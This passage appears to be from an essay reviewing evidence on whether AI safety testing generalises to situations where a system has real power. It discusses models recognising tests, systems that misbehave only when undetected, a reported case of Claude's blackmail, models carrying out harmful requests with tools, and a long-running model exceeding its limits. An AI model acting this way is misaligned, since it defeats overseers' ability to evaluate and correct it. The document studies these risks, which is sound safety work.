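Unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind, in which case these results overstate the models' ability to rediscover it. The results could also be too low, because the training rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm and may have taught them to avoid the idea even when they could have reached it. Detailed hints raised Gemma's average recovery from 35% to 73%, so it could still write most of the programs once it had the idea. The models were small, so this is weak evidence about the best current ones.

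Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models have no mechanism for inventing new explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but says they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. His example is general relativity. Newton's physics had almost no known errors when Einstein replaced it, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little from looking for an alternative.

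This argument applies better to training than to what a trained model can do. A model that reasons at length can explore an idea that didn't arise from a prediction error, such as what a person in free fall would feel. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Success would be very strong evidence that the model had gone beyond its training data, provided that no later physics had leaked in. Until models trained on old text are much better than talkie, failure would mean little.

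### The argument from real power

The situations that matter most for safety may need no new physics or unusual wording. An AI system might get control of a company's accounts, a power grid or the computers that monitor it, and have a real chance to misuse that control. The argument that testing can't tell us what it would do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers check a system's behaviour in situations where they could recover from a failure.
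2. Some later situations will differ from these because the system has real power, including the power to prevent people from correcting it.
3. Training and testing can't fully reproduce this difference.
4. So the system's behaviour in those situations is untested when they first arise.

Yudkowsky makes a strong version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says developers can't train a dangerously powerful system by letting it fail and correcting it, because the first serious failure could kill everyone, so they would have to get it right on the first critical try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem as one of generalising from situations where mistakes are safe to situations where they aren't.

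Statistical theory limits what testing can guarantee. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.03% of similar situations, which still allows up to 300 failures per million. The result guarantees nothing about situations unlike the tests, because the coverage bound needs at least some examples from the new conditions.

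The best reply to the first premise is that developers can deploy a system gradually, giving it a little power, watching what it does, and giving it more only if it behaves well. Each step then resembles the previous one, and early failures are small enough to fix. OpenAI did something like this when it paused access to its long-running internal model, added safeguards and restored limited access.

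Gradual deployment works well for failures that grow with a system's power, such as carelessness, but badly for a system that would misbehave only if it could get away with it, because that system would pass every step until the last. It also depends on developers keeping the steps small, which is hard when a competitor is taking larger ones.

One objection to the second premise is that real power isn't as unfamiliar to a model as it seems. People have written a huge amount about rulers, trustees, embezzlers and officials who refused bribes. A model's training data probably contains more about power and temptation than any person has read, so by the first three definitions these situations may be well within the training distribution.

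But the same text describes people who abuse power, often sympathetically, and a model can learn to predict both kinds of behaviour without adopting the better one. Stories about powerful AI systems may be a worse influence. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that such stories caused Claude's blackmail. But they had success with training on advice about ethical dilemmas, which suggests that writing about hard choices can help if developers train the model to use it.

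### When models recognise tests

A more direct objection to the third premise is that a model responds only to its inputs, so it will behave the same way in a simulated bank as in a real one if the two look exactly alike. Developers could then use the simulation to test how the model would act if it had real power.

Making the simulation good enough is difficult. A real bank has years of consistent records, customers who reply, and money that other systems can confirm. Treutlein and colleagues point out that training data probably discuss the methods people use to test AI systems, though not the exact prompts. To defeat the tests, a model would have to infer the rest from this indirect information. In 2024 they thought models probably could not yet do anything so complicated.

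Models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, good test results overstate how well it will behave in use.

The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises a random 20.6% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 7.9%, which is only slightly too low. But tests that offer an AI control of a bank are probably harder to make convincing than tests of whether it answers rudely. If the model recognised 95% of the bank tests, its measured rate on them would be 0.5%, and developers would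 underestimate misbehaviour most in the most important situations.

Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence, because a model that hides its faults from testers would be less likely to misbehave there. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, unless researchers can show that the model took the test for a real situation or that it would behave the same either way. Written reasoning that never mentions a test isn't enough to show this, since the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

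### Whether values or capabilities carry over further

How a model would behave with real power is untested, which doesn't mean it would behave badly. Whether to expect bad behaviour depends on how well the model's values carry over to new situations where its abilities still work.

Yudkowsky expects capabilities to carry over further than values. He argues that failed plans correct a system's false beliefs and poor planning, but nothing similar corrects a system that successfully pursues the wrong goal. The opposite view is that values carry over further, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. A model can recognise that stealing a country's pension fund is wrong long before it could steal one, and web text contains far more moral judgement than instruction in large-scale theft.

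Some evidence supports the second view. In mathematics, the ability to judge answers seems to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them, and Kutasov and colleagues' advice training improved how the model acted with tools. But Gupta and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when they had tools. In long episodes, OpenAI's long-running model also retained its skills better than it stayed within its limits.

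Qwen3-14B refused most of the same requests in chat, so it could evidently tell that they were harmful. These failures therefore don't show that the models had lost the ability to judge. Pretraining on web text trains a model to predict what people would approve of, but doesn't by itself make the model act on those predictions. There is much better evidence that pretraining teaches models what people value than that they will act on it when they have real power.
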